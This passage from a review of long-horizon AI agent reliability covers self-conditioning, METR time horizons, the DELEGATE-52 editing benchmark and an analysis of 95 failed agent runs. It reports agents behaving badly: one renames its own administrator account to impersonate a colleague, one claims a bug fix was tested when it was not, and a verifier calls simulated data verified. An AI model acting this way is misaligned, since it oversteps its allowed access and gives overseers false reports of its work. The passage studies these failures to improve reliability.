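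The team also looked for self-conditioning in agents doing more realistic work. They read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled it. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted errors. An agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't find a better option, and the team acknowledges that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

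### A wrong count that stays wrong

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) planted a different kind of error. Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records and had to number each reply. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps when Serval didn't interfere. Serval then raised one number by 10 around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later.

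This shows persistence, not self-conditioning, because the model went on adding 1 correctly each time. Its count behaved like the soup shop's stock record.

The ledger also shows how a rising error rate can mislead. The model had to flag any record it had seen before, and its chance of a first error in this part of the task rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. But repeats that came 150 or 300 records after the original could only occur late in the run, and they were harder to recognise. For repeats after 5 or 40 records, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. Part of the rise therefore came from harder questions. (The rest came from false alarms, which also became more common.)

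Neither study planted errors in the leading models of 2026. Self-conditioning is well supported for models that answer directly, but the Qwen3 result gives some reason to expect less of it in models that reason before answering.

### Clearing the history

If visible errors cause new ones, one remedy is to remove them. Sinha and colleagues tried showing the model only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it lasted. This works for a running total because the next reply depends only on the latest total and the new word. Even here, hiding earlier turns only reduces the rate of new errors and doesn't correct a total that is already wrong.

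They also told models to recalculate the whole sum before each turn. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the longer replies soon filled their context windows and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recalculation.

An agent usually needs more of its history than a counting model does. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, cites work by Yang showing that retries fail more often when the failed attempt is still in the context. But clearing the context also removes information about what went wrong. In Vending-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash could not have recovered without a record of its failed attempt to stock the machine.

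*DeLoop* (2026) reports that compressing an agent's context makes it more likely to fail its task and more likely to loop, or repeat an earlier action and get the same result. Claude Code also began repeating itself when a fault deleted its earlier reasoning. *DeLoop* proposes training models on examples of their own loops. For Qwen3-32B, this cut the loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised task success from 37.7% to 44.8%.

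*LEAD* (2026) compares shortening the history with splitting a task into isolated steps, and finds that isolation improves reliability more. Its own method still keeps some nearby context so the model can correct mistakes.

Another option is to leave the error in place and add the correct count. When Serval put a line with the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs dropped the planted error, typically after one step. But the line came from a program that knew the true count, and many agents have no such independent check. By contrast, a list of the record codes seen so far, meant to help the model spot repeats, caused numbering errors in all 20 runs, and so did a block of irrelevant text.

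### When a mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar

Researchers in *imitation learning*, where a program learns by copying an expert, had encountered a related problem years earlier. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver, who keeps the car in the middle of the road. If the program drifts to the edge, it has no examples of how to get back.

Ross and Bagnell derived a limit on the damage in 2010, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives, up to a constant factor, as

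$\text{extra cost} \lesssim \min(H,\ \varepsilon H^2)$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of choosing a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters. The result assumes the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the loss from a bad step is at most 1.

The square comes from adding up the worst cases. At each step there is a chance of about $\varepsilon$ that the program makes its first mistake. If it never recovers, every remaining step may go wrong as well, so a mistake at the first step costs up to $H$, one at the second step up to $H-1$, and so on:

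$\varepsilon\,(H + (H-1) + \dots + 1) \approx \dfrac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$

If the program recovered immediately from every mistake, the expected cost would be only $\varepsilon H$. With an error rate of 0.1%, the expected cost of a 100-step run would be 0.1 with immediate recovery and about 5 with no recovery. For a 200-step run, it would be 0.2 with immediate recovery and about 19 with none.

The bound is a worst case, and it does not explain the counting experiment well. A wrong total does not create an unfamiliar situation, since adding 45 to −8 is no harder than adding it to −18. The vending agent that announced it was closing its business is a better example, because it then faced a situation that a competent manager would never have created.

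Corrective training data can reduce these errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The program acts, an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and those answers are added to its training data. In tests on two video games, DAgger did better than earlier methods.

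After such training, $\varepsilon$ can describe errors in the program's own situations, not just the expert's. If a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost before the program is back on course, the expected extra cost is at most about

$u\,\varepsilon H$

which grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In the 100-step example, $u=3$ gives a cost of 0.3. But some mistakes are irreversible. If the car goes over a cliff, $u$ is as large as the number of steps left, and the square returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, even if it can question the expert during training. Corrective data therefore help only where recovery is possible.

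Reinforcement learning also exposes a model to the consequences of its own mistakes. That may be part of why the Qwen3 reasoning models did not self-condition, though the experiment did not isolate this effect.

### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes a much simpler model in which past errors play no part. His data come from METR, a research organisation that tests agents mainly on programming tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

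In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, however far it has got. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of length $T_{50}$, as a radioactive substance decays:

$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$

The task length for 80% success follows directly:

$\dfrac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \dfrac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$

The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

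Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to a METR statement reproduced in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The ratio is about 0.09. From the same 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and 94% success on 27-minute tasks.

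The longer figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, points out that only 14 of the tasks take people between one and four hours. METR later corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the reduction at up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's figure fell by 20% and its 80% horizon stayed the same, the ratio would still be only about 0.12.

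Self-conditioning cannot explain this mismatch, because it should push the ratio the other way. If the chance of failure rises during a task, the success rate stays high at first and then drops steeply, which brings the two horizons closer together. For example, the ratio would be 0.57 if the failure rate grew in proportion to elapsed time.

Taken at face value, a low ratio suggests that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant failure rate and below 1 for a falling one. The parameter was below 1 for every model (0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones) and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up his assumption of a constant rate.

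He may have conceded too much. He had noted in a footnote to his first paper that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and that mixing tasks with different constant failure rates produces what looks like a falling rate. The table shows a made-up agent with a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
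|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 54% | 98% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.1% | 83% | 50% |

These are Opus 4.5's two horizons, even though the agent's failure rate never changes during a task. The agent fails almost all the long, hard tasks, and its remaining successes come from easy tasks, where its failure rate is low.

Difficulty does vary this much in METR's data. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and failed every time on another third. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each run, all six runs (METR's usual number) would have had the same result on only about 3% of those tasks.

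Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that with the type of curve METR uses, any ratio of a quarter or less could come from a mixture of constant failure rates. It could also come from rates that rise within every task, if difficulty varies enough. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 is therefore compatible with falling, constant and rising rates.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, completing the first hour correctly in two separate runs is exactly as likely as completing two hours correctly in one run. If the rate rises, the second hour is riskier than the first, so completing the first hour twice is more likely. Zhao compared these chances in METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For all five leading models in the original data, the comparison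 suggested that the rate rises over at least part of a task.

That result depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that difficulty varies in the same way among short and long tasks. It also weakened in METR's newer data, where nine of the ten leading models seemed to have a rising rate, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. A rising rate also need not mean that earlier errors cause later ones, because tasks may get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao suggests repeatedly running the same task at several lengths and planting errors in some runs.

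## DELEGATE-52: documents damaged by repeated editing

The errors in the counting experiments stayed in the model's own conversation, but when a model edits a file, it passes its errors on to whoever opens the file next. In April 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research published *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, which introduced a test called DELEGATE-52 to measure how this damage builds up. The test covers documents from 52 professional domains, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and Python programs. They ran it on 19 language models.

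Grading an edit normally requires an expert to write out the correct result. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by giving models pairs of edits that should cancel out, so the correct result is the original document.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The researchers instruct the model to split the ledger into one file per expense category. In a new session, they give it those files and instruct it to merge them into a single ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the merged ledger has the same content as the original. The researchers call such a pair of edits a *round trip* and count it as two interactions.

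Suppose the ledger has 100 entries. While splitting it, the model leaves out a $40 payment, and while merging the files, it copies $18 as $81. The merged ledger has 99 entries, one of them wrong. The model cannot restore the missing payment during the merge because it doesn't have the original ledger in that session. The next round trip, which might convert the amounts to euros and back, starts from the damaged ledger.

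Each run chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The *reconstruction score* after $k$ interactions is

$\text{RS@}k = \text{sim}(s,\ \hat{s}_{k/2})$

where $s$ is the original document, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after $k/2$ round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, which the paper reports as a percentage.

DELEGATE-52 has a program for each domain that extracts a document's content and compares that, because comparing the text letter by letter would penalise harmless changes. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. If $K$ of a document's $N$ parts go missing, the score must fall to $1-K/N$ or lower, so a score of 75% does not mean that exactly a quarter of the content is wrong.

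A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits, and in 93.8% of them the editing model had attempted at least part of the task. In about one edit in six, it had attempted only part. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. A round trip also cannot show which of its two edits caused the damage.

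### Scores after 20 interactions

The main experiment used 310 sets of documents. The originals were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and each came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of *distractors*, related files that the task did not need. The distractors for the Hack Club set included its expense reimbursement policy. The models had no tools and wrote out the edited files in full. The table shows some of the results.

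| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| Average of all 19 | 82.8% | 58.3% | 49.6% |

By the end of a run, the three leading models' scores had fallen by about 25 points on average, and the average fall across all 19 models was about 50. These figures don't measure how often a model makes an error, although the trade news site IT Brew reported that the leading models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time".

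In DELEGATE-52, a model counts as ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was a clear exception among the domains, with 17 of the 19 models meeting this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. In more than 80% of the combinations of model and domain, the final score was 80% or lower.

The models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured files than with prose. This may be partly because developers can check code automatically and reward a model for correct code during training.

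### Larger files, distractors and tools

The researchers tested how document size affected GPT-5.4's score, using one kind of document from each of five domains and no distractors. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, the score fell from 97.3% after one round trip to 91.4% after ten. With 10,000 tokens, it fell from 90.1% to 59.9%.

The extra damage from larger documents seems to have grown more slowly than the number of round trips. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten, which is about five times as much. If every round trip had added the same damage, the effect would have been ten times as large. Laban and colleagues describe the growth more strongly, writing that size and length of interaction "compound multiplicatively" and that the damage from larger documents "snowballs".

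Distractors also did more harm as editing continued. Across four GPT models, removing them raised the average score by 0.9 points after one round trip and 6.0 points after ten. For GPT-5.4 alone, the benefit grew more than tenfold, from 0.4 to 6.3 points, but a starting difference that small could easily be chance.

The same four models did worse when the researchers gave them basic tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. Their scores after 20 interactions were about 6 points lower on average than without tools, even though a program can change one column of a ledger without touching the rest. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 points, scoring 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without.

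The models mostly used the tools to rewrite whole files, which risks the same copying errors as working without tools. GPT-4.1 made about 10% of its edits by running code, and GPT-5.4 made 45%. With tools, the models also processed two to five times as much input. The benchmark deliberately excludes tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the result provides little evidence about those tasks.

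### Does the damage compound?

The paper says that errors "compound over long interaction". Strictly, this would mean that each round trip tended to do more harm than the one before. The next table compares GPT-5.4's scores with two simple forecasts based on its loss of 5.7 points in the first round trip. One assumes that every round trip removes the same proportion of the remaining score, and the other assumes that every round trip removes the same number of points.

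| Interactions | GPT-5.4's score | Same proportion lost each time | Same number of points lost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 6 | 85.4% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| 10 | 79.4% | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| 14 | 74.6% | 66.3% | 60.1% |
| 20 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 43.0% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than either forecast. Its loss per round trip shrank from 5.7 points in the first to 0.6 in the tenth. All 19 models finished above the forecast that assumes a constant proportional loss. GPT-5 came closest to compounding. Its proportional loss rose from 8.5% in the first round trip to about 11.5% in the second and third, but then it fell too.

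Even the constant-proportion forecast is not compounding in the strict sense. If $d_n$ is the share of the score lost after $n$ round trips, and each one destroys a share $r$ of the rest, then

$d_{n+1} = d_n + r(1-d_n) = (1-r)\,d_n + r$

This is the familiar recurrence with a feedback factor of $1-r$, or 0.943 for GPT-5.4. The factor is below 1 because a damaged document has less intact content left for later edits to damage.

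The researchers also extended the runs of four GPT models to 100 interactions. In these runs, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% after 20 interactions, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100, whereas a constant proportional loss would have left about 5%. The damage kept growing, but more and more slowly, so "accumulate" describes it better than "compound".

### Why the damage slows down

Repeated edits are one likely reason. Most sets of documents came with fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the experimenters reused some pairs to reach ten round trips. If a model always drops the comments when it converts a ledger to another format, repeating that conversion removes no more comments.

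In a separate test that supports this, the researchers repeated one pair of edits ten times and compared the result with a normal mixture of edits. With the repeated pair, GPT-5.4 lost 6.0 points in the first round trip and only 6.9 more in the other nine, finishing at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% for mixed edits. (The paper's text gives 88.5% for the repeated pair, but its table lists that score for 16 interactions.) All four models in this test finished 18 to 23 points higher with the repeated pair. Laban and colleagues suspect that their main experiment would have found more damage if no edits had repeated.

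Repeated edits cannot explain all of the slowdown, though. Every set had at least four pairs of edits, so no pair came up twice in the first four round trips, but GPT-5.4's proportional loss still fell from 5.7% in the first to 4.0% in the fourth.

Differences between documents could account for that. Suppose a third of the documents lose 17.1% of their remaining score in every round trip and the rest lose nothing. The average score would be 94.3% after one round trip, 79.7% after five and 71.8% after ten. GPT-5.4's actual scores were 94.3%, 79.4% and 71.5%. The average falls more slowly with each round trip because the fragile documents have less left to lose, even though each document's rate of loss stays constant. Mixing easy and hard tasks similarly made an agent's failure rate appear to fall in METR's data.

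The close match does not prove the explanation, and the example cannot be exactly right, because its average could never fall below 66.7% and GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7% in the longer runs. But documents clearly do differ, as Python shows.

An average across documents cannot rule out compounding within some of them. Every edit ran in a new session, so a model's earlier errors could lead to new ones (self-conditioning) only through the damaged file. An experimenter could test for this effect by having a model make the same edit to an intact and a damaged copy of a document, then counting the new errors in each.

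### A few large drops

Average scores decline smoothly, but most of the damage to individual documents comes from large drops. Laban and colleagues define a *critical failure* as a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. Critical failures accounted for at least 80% of the damage for every model, including 81% for GPT-5.4 and 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Smaller drops added up to between 3 and 8 points per run in all 19 models. The stronger models did better mainly because they had fewer critical failures and had them later.

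In 55% of GPT-5.4's runs, the score had at least one large drop within 20 interactions. These drops lowered the score by an average of 26.4 points across all runs, or about 48 points in the runs where they occurred. The other 45% of runs had only small losses. Few documents therefore scored near the 71.5% average, since most were either nearly intact or badly damaged.

Some of the damage also reversed. GPT-5.4's drops added up to 32.7 points per run, but its final score was only 28.5 points below 100, so it must have regained about 4 points. The paper does not explain these gains. A later edit may occasionally have corrected an earlier mistake, or the comparison programs may have misread a damaged file and then read the next version correctly.

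The drops occur in only a few edits, but a single edit can introduce errors throughout the document. For example, a model that misreads the date format once can get every date in the ledger wrong.

This pattern makes early success a poor guide for anyone who checks a model's work only now and then. GPT-5.4 avoided a large drop in the first round trip in 86% of its runs, but almost half of those runs had one later. A user who checked only the first result would have missed these later drops.

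A spot check after a large drop has a good chance of finding it. If 20 of a ledger's 200 entries are wrong and a bookkeeper compares 20 random entries with the receipts, the chance of missing all the errors is about 11%. If only one entry is wrong, the chance of missing it is 90%. But the bookkeeper needs the receipts or a saved original. If she compares the latest file only with the previous version, errors from earlier edits will appear in both and seem correct, much as the Royal Majesty's two position estimates agreed.

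Checking a sample of the edited file cannot reveal entries that have disappeared, but counting the entries would. Missing content accounted for 70 to 73% of the damage done by the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano. It accounted for only 22 to 27% of the damage done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that companies should check the word count of documents meant to stay the same length. A word count would catch a missing page but not an $18 payment that had become $81. Comparing the ledger's total before and after the edit would catch the wrong amount, but not a payment filed under the wrong category.

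### What a short test can predict

After one round trip, GPT-5 scored 91.5% and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1%, but after ten round trips GPT-5 was almost 16 points behind. At first, slightly fewer GPT-5 runs had large drops (15%, compared with 19% for Kimi), but by the tenth interaction, 57% of GPT-5 runs had them, compared with 48% for Kimi.

The researchers conclude that short tests are not enough, but GPT-5 seems to be an unusual case. Across the 19 models, the rank correlation between scores after one round trip and after ten is about 0.97, where 1 would mean that the order had not changed. A short test therefore ranked the models well but was a poor guide to how much of a document would survive, which matters more to someone deciding whether to hand over the company accounts.

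### Can checks prevent the damage?

The paper attracted a lot of attention, and in May 2026 its three authors published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking in between, and say it does not measure how well a model completes tasks or how satisfied its users are. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34%, which matches the range of the five best models in the paper. They put the average loss in Python at under 1%.

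Microsoft Research also writes in its clarification that current production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, coordination software and domain-specific tools. This is plausible, and the basic tools in the experiment were not the best available. But the clarification includes no measurements of any production system, so it shows only that the experiment did not test such systems, not that they work. The Python scores are not evidence that checks during editing help either, because the models achieved them without running any code.

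The paper's results suggest that having another language model review the edited document may not be a reliable check. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well edited documents matched the originals and compared its ratings with the scores from their own programs. When the two documents were of similar length, so that missing text did not reveal the damage, the correlation was only 0.47. Language models also tended to rate damaged documents too highly. A reviewer told to list every changed amount might do better than one that gives a single rating, but the researchers did not test this.

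Another approach is to let the model change only the lines that need it. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for scientific papers that accepts a small edit only if the document still compiles and the edit does not cite an invented source. If the proposed edit is too long or breaks the rules, the system rewrites the whole section instead. The paper tests this by planting eight kinds of fault in 24 short articles and giving the model one call to repair each. This test can show whether the checks catch a bad repair, but not how much of a document survives a long series of edits.

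*LEDGER* (2026) comes closer to testing repeated editing. Its system uses a map of the dependencies between parts of a document to choose what the model sees, and 160 of its test cases consist of three to five edits that build on one another. These sequences are still much shorter than the 20 interactions in DELEGATE-52, where GPT-5.4 had lost only about 11 points after four.

Small edits can also leave a document inconsistent, because a change in one place often requires changes elsewhere. If a researcher corrects a result in a table, a sentence that calls the result "a large improvement" may no longer be true. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether language models carry such corrections through a scientific paper. Even the best system missed roughly 30% of the difficult cases, in which the sentence that needed updating did not simply repeat the changed fact. So a system that protects the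 rest of a document from accidental changes may also leave it out of date.

The best evidence for checks is still Serval's ledger test, in which a reminder of the correct count removed the planted error. A program could supply a similar reminder for Hack Club's ledger by adding up the payments before each edit. Prose often has no total to compare. Running DELEGATE-52 with and without a check would show how much damage the check prevents. The test is public, so a company that sells such a system could do this.

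The models in the study date from March 2026 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published scores for later ones. Later models probably score higher, since the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. But most of the damage by the best models came from occasional large failures, and as these become rarer, measuring how often they happen takes more and longer runs.

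## Ninety-five failed agent runs: evidence of the error that nobody used

The log of a failed agent run often contains a message or observation that contradicts the agent's mistake. In a November 2026 preprint, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs and reported it in 68. In 60 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input but did not act on it.

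### Waiting for Alex

The paper describes in detail one run that is not among the 95, from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company for testing agents. An agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. The directory then listed two people with that name.

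The agent guessed two web addresses and ran two searches, without success. It then opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". For the remaining 81 turns, it answered every prompt to continue by saying it was waiting for Alex. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

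Mike Chen's name was at the top of the conversation the whole time. The agent added no further false beliefs, unlike the vending agent that mistook a late delivery for a system failure and went on to invent a financial crime. But this agent's original error persisted and used up the rest of the run.

### Tracing a fault to its origin

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions. In 29 of these, the team was Magentic-One, in which an agent called the orchestrator directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. In the other 59, a manager agent used a system called CaptainAgent to assemble a team of specialists. The remaining seven runs come from MAD, a collection of logs from several other systems.

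A separate instance of Claude read each log in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. It looked for the *origin*, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It then recorded how the faulty information passed from step to step, any evidence against it, and any response. It also recorded the *symptom*, the step at which the run gave the wrong answer or stopped. Every step on the form had to refer to a place in the log so a reader could check it.

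In the Who&When runs, the error originated at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run. Many runs were short, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps, but the longest gap was 126 steps.

In 40 of the 95 runs, the failure began when an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In 25, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. In ten, an agent misread or dropped an observation. Most of the rest involved faulty tools or garbled handoffs, including CaptainAgent managers that gave their teams the wrong task.

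People had already labelled the "decisive" step in each Who&When run, the one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Claude traced the error to the same step in 40 of the 88 runs. In 37 others it chose an earlier step, usually because the plan already contained the false assumption that the labelled step acted on. However, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the labels in *DoVer* and considered 14 doubtful, often because the agents had made several attempts in one run, each with its own mistake.

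### What happened to the evidence

| Evidence against the error, before the symptom | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| In an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| Other (presumably no agent saw it) | 1 |

In 32 of the 68 runs that contained evidence of the error, the evidence was already there when the fault began. In one of the runs where an agent acknowledged the evidence, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

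A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, by the agent at fault or its orchestrator in 17, by a tool or verifier in nine, and by another agent in three. In 14 further runs, an agent expressed doubt and nobody followed it up. Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan. No response completely removed the faulty information, and only four removed part of it.

That zero follows largely from the definition of an origin. If agents had completely repaired a fault in time, its consequences would not have reached the failure, so Claude would have picked a different fault. In 11 runs Claude placed the origin later than the human label, and in most of these the labelled step was a real error that the agents later fixed. The zero therefore covers only the errors that survived and can't show how often agents recover. A similar bias affects the seven runs in which an agent acted on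 the evidence, because an agent that uses such evidence well often succeeds, and a collection of failures excludes successful runs.

### Why a new plan can repeat the old error

Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress record that can reveal when its team of agents is stuck in a loop. A deviation was flagged in 41% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 25% of CaptainAgent's. But the new plans typically changed the next action without changing the belief that had caused the loop.

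Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a report is on a company's website. After ten failed searches, it notices the loop and decides to browse the site's menus. This plan would be sensible if the report were there, but it fails for the same reason the searches did. In the recurrence, the agent has changed its next step, but the existing error carries over with a feedback factor of 1. To escape, the agent would have to re-examine its reason for believing the report is on that site.

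Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error originated would have been enough to recover in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. An agent that restarts with a garbled task description is wrong again immediately, unlike a Patriot battery, which had the correct time after a restart. In the other four runs, faulty information had already spread to shared records.

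These numbers are rough. Some of the 56 might have made a better plan the second time by chance. But 34 of the 95 runs had a second, independent cause of failure, so correcting the first fault might not have made them succeed.

Restoring an agent's memory also doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. The renamed account would keep its new name, and an agent that forgets it has sent a payment may send it again. Wang and colleagues cite a test called UndoBench, in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the original action in 53% of trials.

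### Four proposed controls

Claude also judged which controls would have detected each fault and been able to act on it. Several controls could qualify for the same run, but only one could be the most direct.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judge that reads unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task requirements fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
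| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Sources attached to stored facts | 36 | 20 |

Nobody reran the agents with any of these controls in place. The figures are judgements by a language model that already knew each run had failed, so they are better read as a list of things to test than as success rates. (Saved checkpoints reached only one run by this standard, presumably because a saved copy cannot detect that anything is wrong.)

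Task requirements fixed before work begins state the goal, the permitted actions and the evidence needed for completion. They would have ruled out renaming an account, since the agent only needed to read the directory. If someone writes the requirements from the user's original request, they could also expose a manager's garbled instructions.

Attaching sources to stored facts works best against invented facts. In another run, a team of agents called HyperAgent was fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. One agent ran a test script whose only output was a message about fonts, but it reported that the issue "has been resolved" and ended with "The above output is just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results and declared the fix tested. The system could have prevented this by requiring agents to link every claim about a test to a record of that test. But a source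 can be out of date, and when one changes, the system has to find every conclusion that relied on it.

An agent can recheck a belief by looking at the environment before acting, for example by reading the recipient's name before sending a message. This check is independent as long as the agent looks at the thing itself and not at its own notes. The agent also has to be able to see the relevant state with little effort. This control has some experimental support. According to Wang and colleagues, LongHorizon-Harness, a system that keeps its record of the task outside the model and updates it with facts verified in the environment, improved results on two agent tests.

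The separate judge could catch the error in the most runs, but that estimate assumes the judge would notice the evidence when it read it. In 41 runs, the working agents had the same evidence and never mentioned it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested six leading models as judges of finished runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The best judge picked exactly the right step in 27% of failed programming runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs.

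Judges were better at recognising that a run contained a mistake, but they were not reliable at that either. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty programming runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the correct runs but missed two thirds of the faulty ones. Halting an agent whenever GPT-5.5 flagged a mistake would interrupt more than half of the correct runs.

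### What 95 failures cannot show

Claude's annotations have no human agreement score. Wang and colleagues call a human check of a subset the obvious next step, and expect that it could change some of the fault-type labels. Claude rated its own confidence as high for 38 of the 95 records, medium for 55 and low for two. The sample is not random, because Wang and colleagues annotated the runs in batches until their budget ran out, though its run lengths match those in Who&When. The Who&When agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may handle evidence better.

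The tasks were questions and programming problems in sandboxes, closed environments where mistakes do no outside harm. In 92 runs, no action touched a shared or external system. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about errors like the renamed account, which are the hardest to undo.

Some runs also ended for reasons unrelated to the agents' beliefs. In 26 of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and the orchestrator crashed. In 25 of these, the test software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The test itself had failed without reporting an error, and in 21 of the 25 runs the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator. About 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs in the sample ended this way, and some of those agents might have used the evidence if they had been able to continue.

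The lack of successful runs is a bigger problem for building an alarm on these findings. Suppose half of all runs fail, and an alarm goes off whenever a log contains evidence against an agent's belief. It would go off in 72% of the failed runs. If such evidence appeared in 10% of successful runs, about 88% of the alarms would come from failed runs. If it appeared in 60% of them, only about 55% would, little better than guessing. Successful runs could easily contain misleading evidence, such as an old web page that contradicts a correct belief.

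### Studies that include successful runs

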